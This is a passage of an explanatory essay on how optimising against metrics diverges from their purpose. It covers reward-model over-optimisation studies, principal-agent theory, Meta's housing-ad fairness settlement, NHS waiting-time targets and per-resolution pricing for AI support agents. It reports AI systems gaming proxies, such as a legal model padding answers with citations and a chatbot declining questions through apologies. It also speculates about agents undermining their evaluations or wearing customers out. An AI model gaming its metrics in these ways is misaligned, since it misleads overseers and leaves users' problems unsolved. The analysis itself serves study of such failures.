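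Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, the models that score answers during training. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 that a chatbot had generated. Most sets of scores looked approximately normally distributed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards and found none that would exploit the weakness. A chatbot that used the best one for 1% of its replies would raise its average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original chatbot. They could not search all possible text, and both reward models were small by today's standards. But their evidence suggests that reward models don't usually have heavy tails, though the danger is still worth checking for.

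Light tails are not enough, however, if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the metric is right on average at every level of *V*, but is exact for very good and very bad systems and erratic for middling ones (*V* between −1 and 1). As the pass mark rises, the systems that clear it are almost all middling ones with large errors in their favour, so their average *V* never gets above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the calculation leads to 1, the top of the middling band.) An automated grader that scores excellent and terrible summaries accurately but the rest erratically would have this fault, and a pilot study that tested the grader only for bias would miss it.

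Most behavioural targets are percentages, so they are bounded between 0 and 100. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result, so an error-rate cap is safer in this respect than a fee for every dollar saved. But bounding a metric also discards information. In their example, a trading system whose rewards are cut off at a maximum and a minimum has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. An error rate likewise counts giving a wrong opening hour and wrongly promising a $50,000 refund as one mistake each.

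### What happened when researchers over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues (2022) made the best-known measurements of how a metric diverges from the property it stands for as a model is optimised against it. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

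They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, has the language model write *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-*n* closely followed the curve

*d*(α − β*d*).

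Here α is the rate of improvement at the start and β is the rate at which the gains wear off. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β log *d*) worked better.

Normally distributed, independent noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because under such noise the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which continued optimisation leads the language model to produce answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will reward length far beyond the point where it helps. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial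 behaviour and warned against extrapolating to systems capable of it.

They also found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, and that beyond that, more data and larger proxies both helped. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training sooner. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it started better, but it peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. The setting was artificial, though. The gold standard was another reward model, which may share blind spots with the proxies, and the experiment could not detect errors in what human judges say they prefer.

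Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in newer methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted those results with half the error of a simple quadratic. Lengthening answers is one of the best-known ways to inflate a score, but correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

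Retraining on fresh data helps, but less each time. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would produce a gain proportional to log *k*, so going from one round to two would gain as much as going from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, with diminishing returns.

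Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how hard one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Optimising beyond what the data supports brings no further gain and risks a loss. They tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. Taken at face value, the formula implies that 500 times as much data supports only about 40% more improvement. For their smallest proxies, growth with the plain logarithm fitted about as well as growth with its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. A retailer that measured its error rate in a pilot with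 600 customers could reasonably ask for a modest improvement, but has little basis for demanding a tenfold one.

A metric can rise without any improvement in the property it stands for, even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal language. Over about 15,000 scored answers, this proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The model learned to fill its answers with citations and legalese up to the length limit. A law firm whose contract for this system set a target for citations per answer would have seen steady progress towards it.

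Light optimisation is not always safe either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a model small enough to calculate exactly. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, the true reward rises from about 0.31 to 0.67, then drops to 0.40 under stronger optimisation. A more limited form of optimisation leaves the true reward at 0.60, avoiding most of the fall. But when the proxy's largest error is the same size (0.9) and concerns an output that is already common, the same limited method brings the true reward down to 0.04 while the proxy reward is 0.87.

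### Paying for one task among several

Economists studied a similar problem with human workers long before reward models existed. In a principal–agent model, a principal pays an agent to do work that the principal cannot fully observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when the work has several parts and only some are easy to measure.

One of their examples was the American debate about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, because the tests covered only basic skills. Similarly, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality, and if it can check quality, workers may neglect the machines.

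In the formal model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort is a burden. The principal sees only noisy signals of that effort and pays a wage that rises with them. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on the case in which the burden depends only on total effort, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. They find that the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the incentive should be on the task that can be measured. In some cases the best contract pays a fixed wage and ignores good, objective performance data. A fixed wage makes sense only if the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

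The right size of the penalty on the error rate therefore depends on how well the retailer can observe everything else, including tone, privacy and whether the chatbot understood the question. If the retailer can observe very little of this, a tenth of the fee may be too much. The theory also suggests putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weak ones. A retailer could pay one supplier by results for parcel tracking and another a flat fee for complaints. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some supporting evidence, such as the tendency of electronics firms to employ their own sales staff when sales performance is hard to measure, but their main contribution is the theory.

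*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) analyzes a single agent whose pay depends on something other than the principal's objective. Baker showed that such contracts generally fail to produce the ideal effort, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. How well they work depends on how the performance measure relates to the objective.

An overall correlation between a metric and the property it stands for can be misleading. Suppose an hour spent improving a chatbot's answers about opening hours cuts the error rate by 0.2 percentage points and solves 10 more problems a week, while an hour spent on refunds cuts it by only 0.05 points but solves 100 more. A vendor with a bonus for lowering the error rate will work on opening hours. Across the market, chatbots with low error rates might still solve the most problems, because well-funded vendors do better at everything. The retailer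 needs to know whether the actions that improve the metric most also solve the most problems.

### A small model of gaming

A few lines of algebra show how much of a reported gain may be gaming. Suppose a contractor must raise the metric by *T*. It can use real improvement, *a*, or gaming, *g*, and each adds to the metric point for point, so *a* + *g* = *T*. The total cost is

*a*²/2 + *cg*²/2.

Because of the squares, each further step costs more than the last. The number *c* is the cost of gaming relative to real work, so gaming is cheaper when *c* is below 1.

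The contractor spends least when one more point costs the same through real work as through gaming. That cost is *a* for real work and *cg* for gaming, so *a* = *cg*. Since *a* + *g* = *T*, it follows that *g* = *T*/(1 + *c*). If *c* = 0.25, then *g* = 0.8*T*, so 80% of the measured gain is gaming. With a target of 10 points, the contractor improves the property by 2 and games the other 8, at a total cost of 10. Meeting the target entirely through real work would have cost 50.

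The share of the reported gain that comes from gaming depends only on *c*, so raising the target doesn't change it. The share would be half if gaming cost the same as real work and a fifth if it cost four times as much. This contractor would have done nothing without a target, so the buyer is 2 points better off, though it may believe it is 10 points better off. On these assumptions, most of the reported gain is false, but gaming doesn't reduce real effort.

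Gaming a metric reduces real improvement when both require something the vendor cannot easily expand, such as its engineers' time. Suppose a vendor's team has 10 days a month to work on a retailer's chatbot. A day of real work adds one point to both the metric and the property it stands for, while a day of gaming adds four points to the metric and nothing to the property. With no target, the team would spend all 10 days on real work, and both would rise by 10. If a new contract requires the metric to rise by 25, the team has to spend five days gaming, which adds 20 points, and has five days left for real work. The metric rises by 25 and the property by 5, half of what the retailer would have got without the target.

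Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that cost depends on total effort leads to the same kind of competition. A large vendor that can hire more engineers is closer to the algebraic model, and a small one with a fixed team is closer to the 10-day example. Some gaming also harms the property directly. The retailer's chatbot lost 126 correct answers because of the apologies themselves, not because the engineers lacked time to improve it.

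### A 2026 claim that reward hacking is inevitable

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, March 2026) applies multitask theory to AI systems and draws a much stronger conclusion. Wang and Huang claim to prove, from axioms that no alignment researcher should deny, that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. On this view, reward hacking is a permanent feature of evaluation that engineers cannot fix.

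The main result uses four axioms: output quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. In the model, the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. The buyer gives dimension *i* a weight *wᵢ*, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a weight *rᵢ*. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much the agent responds to the evaluation rather than to the buyer's priorities. The agent acts as if its weights were λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*wᵢ* for covered dimensions and (1 − λ)*wᵢ* for the others.

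Suppose a buyer values a chatbot's accuracy and clarity equally, with a weight of 1 on each. The evaluation covers only accuracy, with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weight is then 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity. If each quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent does best by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. Out of 10 units, accuracy gets 8 and clarity gets 2, whereas the buyer would want 5 for each. This is a serious misallocation, but it reduces the buyer's total value by only about 5%. Even if some distortion is inevitable, the proof doesn't show that it is large.

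The claim that distortion is inevitable also has a gap. Suppose the evaluation is a single score equal to the buyer's total value. It has one dimension and quality has two, so the second axiom holds. But an agent that maximises this score will choose 5 and 5, with no distortion. Wang and Huang argue that a single score leaves every direction but one uncontrolled, but in this case movement in the other directions makes no difference to the buyer. Their result comes from the formula for the agent's weights, which assumes that the evaluation covers some dimensions separately and ignores the rest. The formula may often be realistic, since no buyer has a perfect score. But it is an additional assumption about what the metric omits, and it does not follow from evaluations being finite.

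A second difficulty is that the model's agent divides its effort perfectly without any evaluation, because its weights are then all (1 − λ)*wᵢ*, in the same proportions as the buyer's. The agent always spends its whole budget and already shares the buyer's priorities to some extent, so evaluation can only worsen how it divides its effort. Developers use evaluations because untrained AI models don't behave like that. The model also assumes a fixed budget, so more effort on accuracy means less on clarity. Wang and Huang acknowledge that work on one quality may improve another, which would reduce the distortion.

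The second main result concerns agents that use tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. Quality then includes how each pair of tools works together, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 give at least 210. If the testing budget grows more slowly than that, tests will cover a shrinking share of the dimensions as tools are added. This part is plausible and useful to anyone buying an agent.

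Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion must get worse as coverage shrinks, but their first result doesn't establish the relationship they rely on, and the example above contradicts their conclusion. With 100 equally valued qualities and the same assumptions, the buyer loses about 5% of the total value when an evaluation covers 50 of them, and about 0.5% when it covers only one. This too follows from assuming that the agent behaves ideally when nobody is testing it. Their argument doesn't prove that agents with more tools are harder to hold to a target, though they may well be.

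Wang and Huang report no experiments. They propose a distortion index, which is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the buyer's. Developers could estimate it before releasing a system, but it ranks effort reliably only if the buyer values every dimension equally. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start putting effort into weakening the evaluation itself, but they acknowledge having only part of a proof. The practical advice still holds despite these objections. A buyer can list the qualities it cares about, compare its own weights with those implied by the metric, and look first at the qualities where the weights differ most. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would support the same exercise without any claim of inevitability.

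### When metric and property stay together

An unhackable metric would have to rank all possible systems in the same order as the property does, according to a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that Aouad and colleagues cite. Few real metrics could meet that condition. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also proves that for any mismatch, however small, there is some proxy that would be catastrophic to optimise. It adds that the proxy in its proof is not a natural one, and that the result does not show how often training would produce such proxies.

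A buyer needs only for the property to improve when the contractor responds to the target, which is much less than a guarantee. This is realistic if errors in the metric are small compared with the real differences between systems, have no heavy tail and are no worse for mediocre systems than for good ones. The retailer could check much of this by having people read a sample of transcripts from the chatbots with the best scores. An average across all the chatbots would reveal little about the errors among these top scorers.

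The target also has to stay within the range that the evidence covers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study highly capable AI systems that pursue a fixed and slightly wrong objective in a complex environment. They give conditions under which great competence leads to catastrophe while simple or random behaviour is safe, and they find that the right limit on capability makes outcomes valuable as well as safe. A customer-support contract is a very different setting, but the same caution applies to its thresholds. If chatbots in the pilot had error rates between 2% and 7%, the retailer has seen a chatbot meet a cap of 2%, but not one of 0.01%.

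For incentives to keep a metric tied to the property it stands for, real improvement should be the cheapest way to raise the metric, or cost little more than gaming it. If work on important qualities that the metric omits needs the same engineers, the penalty for missing the target should be small. These conditions can change during a contract. A vendor usually makes the easy improvements first, so further improvement gets more expensive, while a trick such as declining hard questions costs the same every quarter. A vendor that met the target mostly through real improvement in the first year may therefore meet it mostly through gaming in the third, even though neither the metric nor the vendor's character has changed.

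How easy a target is to game depends heavily on what the contract counts. If the retailer's contract had counted every unanswered question as an error, the 180 apologies would have raised the error rate to 19.4%.

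## Meeting a target through its definitions

A contract that sets a target also has to define what counts toward meeting it. A contractor can sometimes satisfy the definition while the people the target was meant to help gain little. The best public evidence of this for an AI system comes from a dispute over housing ads. In June 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a case in which the US government accused it of discriminating in how it distributed those ads.

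The complaint in *United States v. Meta Platforms*, as summarised on the Justice Department's web page, alleged that Meta's housing ad system discriminated by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. Advertisers choose which users may see an ad, but Meta's algorithms select which of those users see it, partly by predicting who will click. Meta (2023) accepts that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups even when advertisers cannot target by gender, age or zip code. A landlord could open an ad to everyone in a city and still have it shown mostly to white people.

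Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the delivery of housing ads more even. The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. Meta also chose to extend the system to ads for jobs and credit, which the settlement did not cover.

### How the system turns an audience into a percentage

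The calculation starts with the eligible audience, which is all users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's services in the past 30 days. An impression is one display of an ad to one user. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all impressions, from every advertiser, that the eligible audience received in those 30 days.

Suppose the eligible audience is 1,000 women who each saw 300 ads and 1,000 men who each saw 200. The women received 300,000 of the 500,000 impressions, so their eligible ratio is 60% and the men's is 40%. The standard for even delivery is therefore each group's share of impressions, not its share of people. A group that spends less time on Facebook has a lower eligible ratio, so the system's target for that group is fewer housing ads.

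The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of one particular ad. If Meta shows a flat-rental ad 1,000 times, 700 of them to women, the delivery ratios are 70% and 30%. The ad's variance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of ratios:

½ × (|0.60 − 0.70| + |0.40 − 0.30|) = 0.10, or 10%.

This measure is roughly the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the ratios match, so it differs from the statistical variance. Here, 100 of the 1,000 impressions would have to move from women to men.

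Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which it takes from users' profiles, and for race, which it has to estimate. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and where they live to calculate the probability that they belong to a racial group. Meta assigns the person to one of four groups (African American, Hispanic, white or other) when the probability passes 50%. It adds random noise to the counts for each group so that nobody can use them to work out an individual's estimated race.

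To change who sees an ad, the system changes its bids. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, Meta runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user, and the one with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Most advertisers only set a budget and leave the bidding to Meta. Suppose Meta bids $2 to show an ad to a particular man, the action rate is 3% and the quality score is 0.01. The ad's total value is then 0.07, and it would lose to a rival ad with a total value of 0.08. If men are getting too few impressions of the ad, the VRS can multiply the bid by 1.25, which raises the total value to 0.085 and wins the auction. It can also lower bids for a group that is getting too many. A machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower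 a bid, using the latest noisy measurement of variance and a numerical summary of the user that does not state their race or sex. Advertisers don't learn what adjustments the system made or what they cost.

The settlement sets eight targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. There is one target for each combination of two limits (10% and 5%), two characteristics and two overlapping sets of ads. Meta had to meet them in stages. For sex at the 10% limit, among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the target rose from 82.6% in April 2023 to 91.7% in December and then stayed there. The table gives the final targets and the results for May to August 2024 from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's figures.

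| Characteristic and variance limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed all eight. These targets are far more exact than the federal purchasing rules on neutrality, and a court could enforce them.

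### What the reviewer recomputes

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse a file with one line for each housing ad, giving the impressions for each group and the variance. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and coverage from that file and compares its results with Meta's. In the fifth report, the difference was zero for all eight targets, as expected when two parties apply the same formula to the same data.

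Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, object that the review does little to establish whether the impression counts are right. The reviewer places no test ads, cannot inspect Meta's internal data and receives no information on costs. Meta's random noise could also be used to explain away any discrepancy an outsider found.

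Guidehouse's report describes somewhat more work than this criticism suggests. The firm invented a data set of 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads, had Meta process it, and compared the output with its own. The two counts of users in each racial group differed by at most about 0.02%. Guidehouse also recalculated coverage as if every ad with a small sample or inconsistent counts had failed. The largest change was a drop in one race result from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. These checks are good evidence that Meta's calculation works as described, but not that the real data going into it are correct.

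The reviewer formally had broader access. The Justice Department (2023) announced that Meta had to make available "any information necessary to verify compliance" and that the court would settle disputes over what Meta had to provide. But compliance meant meeting the agreed metrics, so even a reviewer with perfect access would have had no reason to ask how many different people saw each ad.

### What the terms allow

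Imana and colleagues identify three ways in which the wording of the targets allows Meta to meet them without improving people's access to housing ads. All three exist regardless of what Meta did in practice.

The metric counts impressions rather than people. Suppose the eligible audience for a flat ad is half men and half women, and Meta shows the ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend basing variance on reach, the number of different users who see the ad.

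Coverage also counts every ad equally, however many people see it. Suppose 92 ads with just over 1,000 impressions each are within the 10% limit for sex, and 8 ads with a million impressions each are not. Coverage is 92%, which meets the 91.7% target, but the compliant ads account for about 92,000 of 8.1 million impressions, or 1.1%.

Real ads vary in size almost as much. Imana and colleagues sampled about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions, assuming that housing and job ads follow a similar pattern. The sample had 1.3 billion impressions. The 81% target for race lets Meta leave 19% of ads outside the limit. If Meta picked those ads at random, about 19% of impressions would be exempt, but if it picked the largest ads, 78.9% would be. At the 5% limit, where 39% of ads may fail, exempting the largest would leave out 90.3% of impressions. Separate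 targets for small and large ads would prevent this.

There is no evidence that Meta exempted the large ads. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence that it didn't, since coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than in the wider set that included smaller ads. But an ad with 1,001 impressions is in the same category as one with a million, so the figures don't show coverage for the very largest campaigns.

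The third possibility is levelling down, making two groups equal by giving the better-off group less. Suppose the eligible ratios are equal and an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, with one impression each. Its variance is 10%. If Meta stops showing it to 200 of the women, it reaches 400 of each and the variance falls to zero, but nobody gains. Showing it to 500 of each, or 600 of each, would also bring the variance to zero without reducing the total. The formula gives all three outcomes the same variance because it uses only shares. Researchers had seen this danger before in simulations of ad delivery. The abstract of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also reports cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

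The limits are also loose for small groups. Suppose Black users receive 10% of eligible impressions and white users 65%. If Meta shows an ad to no Black users and gives their share to white users, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. The ad meets the 10% limit, although it excludes one of the groups that the settlement was meant to protect. It would fail the 5% limit, but the terms allow up to 39% of the larger ads to fail that limit and don't cap how far a failing ad may exceed it.

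The targets also cover only sex and race, although the complaint named seven characteristics. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide published by the non-profit Upturn and based on Imana and colleagues' research, notes that the system does not address disability, national origin, or discrimination against combinations of groups. For example, if an ad's 1,000 impressions are split equally between Black men and white women, its delivery is even by sex and by race, although no Black woman has seen it.

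### What happened when researchers ran the same ad twice

To find out what the system did in practice, Imana and colleagues bought Facebook ads as ordinary customers. They ran two identical copies of each ad but declared one a housing ad, which switches on the VRS. They used ads that weren't for housing, because Meta may reject a real housing ad without the label but does not seem to reject a non-housing ad that has it.

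Two of the six ads were for universities, and the others were for insurance, financial services, a hair product and golf. The researchers expected Meta's algorithms to show the hair product ad mainly to Black women and the golf ad mainly to white men. They built audiences from North Carolina's voter register, which records race and sex, with 7,500 people each from four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and got about 1,500 impressions on average. The researchers ran every pair on three audiences in each of two sets of experiments, one measuring sex and the other race, for a total of 36 pairs.

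The system did what the settlement required. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

One step in this calculation favours the system. Meta doesn't publish eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads with the VRS on, and those ratios were bound to lie close to their own average. But the estimated eligible ratio for Black users, 42%, is probably about right. Meta could match a larger share of the white people on the researchers' lists to Facebook accounts than of the Black people, and 43% of the people it matched were Black.

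The system also reduced the number of people each ad reached by 9.82% on average, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because an advertiser who reaches fewer people with a fixed $20 budget pays more for each one. This is plausibly because the system bids more for users who are harder to win, which uses up the budget sooner. Meta keeps its revenue, while the loss falls on the advertiser and the people who no longer see the ad.

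Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six experiments with the hair-product ad. In four of them, both groups got less exposure with the system on than without it. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially with no matching rise for the other. Levelling down happened in practice, but the evidence is six small experiments with one ad unrelated to housing. The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, which they say does not affect their conclusions. The two versions of each ad went to different audiences, to keep them from bidding against each other, so some of the difference could be due to competition from other advertisers. The method also attributes every effect of the housing label to the VRS.

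None of these tests shows whether Meta exempted large ads, because every test ad was a small one.

The researchers ran the hair-product ad again, this time declaring it an ad for employment or credit. Meta had said it applied the VRS to those ads too, but no court had set a target for them. Without the VRS, 60–65% of the ad's audience was Black. With the housing label, the share was 43–44%. With the employment and credit labels, it was 55–60%, which left the variance above 10%. Imana and colleagues conclude that self-regulation is rarely enough. Their results also suggest that the court-approved target, despite its gaps, changed Meta's behaviour far more than a voluntary promise did.

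### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested whether even delivery requires levelling down. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign using the VRS. They made 36 comparisons with the same six ads. In the great majority, splitting the budget reached more people in every group, and so cost less per person reached.

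This shows that at least some of the loss came from the way Meta chose to meet the target. Meta might not be able to simply switch to the other method, though. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach, and dividing a budget among many combinations of characteristics would be difficult. The settlement also forbids Meta from offering housing advertisers any option that directly describes or relates to a protected characteristic, so landlords could not run these campaigns themselves. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the estimates of race it already uses to calculate variance. Imana and colleagues offer the method only as an example of what is possible.

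They also suggest the smaller change of requiring that the VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions. Under that rule, Meta could not have cut the number of women shown the ad from 600 to 400 without showing it to someone else.

### Did Meta comply in form only?

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) says the system helps to "advance more equitable delivery" of housing ads and notes that the reviewer verified its compliance. Both claims are fair. If the government wanted algorithms to stop steering ads towards particular groups, the evidence suggests that Meta achieved much of this, and reaching about a tenth fewer people may be an acceptable trade-off.

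Imana and colleagues judge the system by a different property, access to opportunities, as does Ebadolahi. It did badly by that standard because fewer people saw each ad and in several tests no group gained. The parties to the settlement never had to choose between these two properties, just as the retailer's contract never stated whether the 2% cap was meant to prevent false answers or to solve customers' problems. A government lawyer who cared about access could easily have added a target for reach, since Meta already reports reach to its advertisers.

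The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet these coverage targets, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to it. The public record stops much earlier. The Justice Department's case page, dated 21 January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025), a page kept by federal prosecutors in New York, is dated 24 January 2025. At three reports a year, results for another five periods should have followed before the settlement ended. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that Meta's help page on special ad categories still covered housing on 1 August. That suggests Meta kept the label after the settlement ended, but the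 page does not mention the VRS, and Meta could keep the label while loosening the limits that come with it.

### Waiting times in English hospitals and ambulance services

Definitions caused similar trouble in England's National Health Service, where better data let economists separate real gains from false ones. From 2000 the government set waiting-time targets, published each hospital's results and threatened to remove managers who missed the targets. The earlier examples of patients queuing in ambulances and trolleys renamed as beds come from Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), which describes how much depended on what the targets counted.

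Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. But the services decided which calls were life-threatening, and the proportion of calls they classified this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. They also started timing calls at different points. A service could therefore improve its score by reclassifying calls or timing them from a later point, without any ambulance arriving sooner.

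At Bristol Eye Hospital, the target applied to new outpatients. The hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and an estimated 25 or more patients lost some of their sight as a result. This is more serious than a misleading figure because the hospital took care away from patients who needed it, such as those with glaucoma and other chronic diseases who depend on follow-up appointments, and gave it to patients the target covered.

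Bevan and Hood also describe a useful statistical test. A graph of ambulance response times should fall fairly smoothly after its peak. In some services it spiked at eight minutes and dropped suddenly just afterwards, which strongly suggests that staff had altered the records of ambulances that arrived slightly late. Guidehouse reported a superficially similar pattern in Meta's data, with more housing ads just below the 5% and 10% limits for race than just above them. That alone proves little, because any smoothly falling graph has the same property. An unusual cluster of ads just under a limit would be stronger evidence, and would probably mean that the system stopped correcting each ad as soon as the ad met the limit.

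Reported waits fell steeply, but Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine. In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues estimated this by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the same regime. They found that the share of patients with long waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. The size of the effect depended on whether they used published or unpublished figures, but both showed a fall.

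Their later paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), looked for the side effects that multitask theory predicts. They compared hospitals within England under more or less pressure from the targets, and found no sign that hospitals neglected less closely monitored care or sent patients home in worse health. This is some of the best evidence that a target can improve the property despite the incentive to game it. Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may work where people widely agree that performance has to improve. It probably also helped that patients themselves want shorter waits for operations, so the metric was close to the property.

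The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Propper and colleagues studied waits for planned treatment, whereas many of the most striking examples of gaming come from ambulance services and emergency departments. An average across many hospitals can also improve while one eye hospital harms its patients.

Emergency care also made real gains. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) that the four-hour target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. The target also distorted medical decisions by leading doctors to admit more patients to hospital than they otherwise would have. Gruber and colleagues nevertheless attributed most of the benefit to the shorter waits, and judged the policy worth its cost.

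### When a customer stops replying

When the vendor of an AI customer-support agent charges per resolution, the definition of "resolved" determines the bill. A customer who gets an answer and never writes back is hard to classify, because they may be satisfied or may have given up.

Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, charged $0.99 per resolution under its 2025 terms. It counted a request as resolved if the customer indicated that the answer was satisfactory (a "confirmed" resolution) or left after Fin's last answer without asking for further help (an "assumed" resolution). Zendesk, a competitor, was somewhat stricter in the same period. It waited until a conversation had been inactive for 72 hours and then used a language model to assess whether the agent had dealt with the request.

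Suppose the retailer's chatbot handles 1,000 conversations under a rule like Intercom's. In 300, the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 200 the customer asks for a person, and in 500 the customer stops replying. The vendor reports 800 resolutions, a rate of 80%, and charges $792. If 350 of the silent customers were satisfied and 150 gave up, the true rate is 65%, and the retailer has paid $148.50 for unsolved problems.

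Counting only confirmed resolutions would undercount the customers helped. Most people don't thank a chatbot for telling them when a shop closes, so the vendor would earn nothing from the 350 silent customers it helped. Some assumption about silence is reasonable, and a retailer that knows about the assumption can bargain for a lower price per resolution.

A lower price would not remove the incentive, though. Under a rule that counts silence as a resolution, the vendor earns the same $0.99 whether a customer leaves happy or frustrated, and loses it if the customer asks for a person. The vendor can raise its income, while still meeting the definition, by making the option to ask for a person harder to find or by having the chatbot ask for an order number again. This could happen without the operator intending it, because an agent trained to maximise resolutions could learn to tire customers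 out, just as the earlier chatbot learned to apologise.

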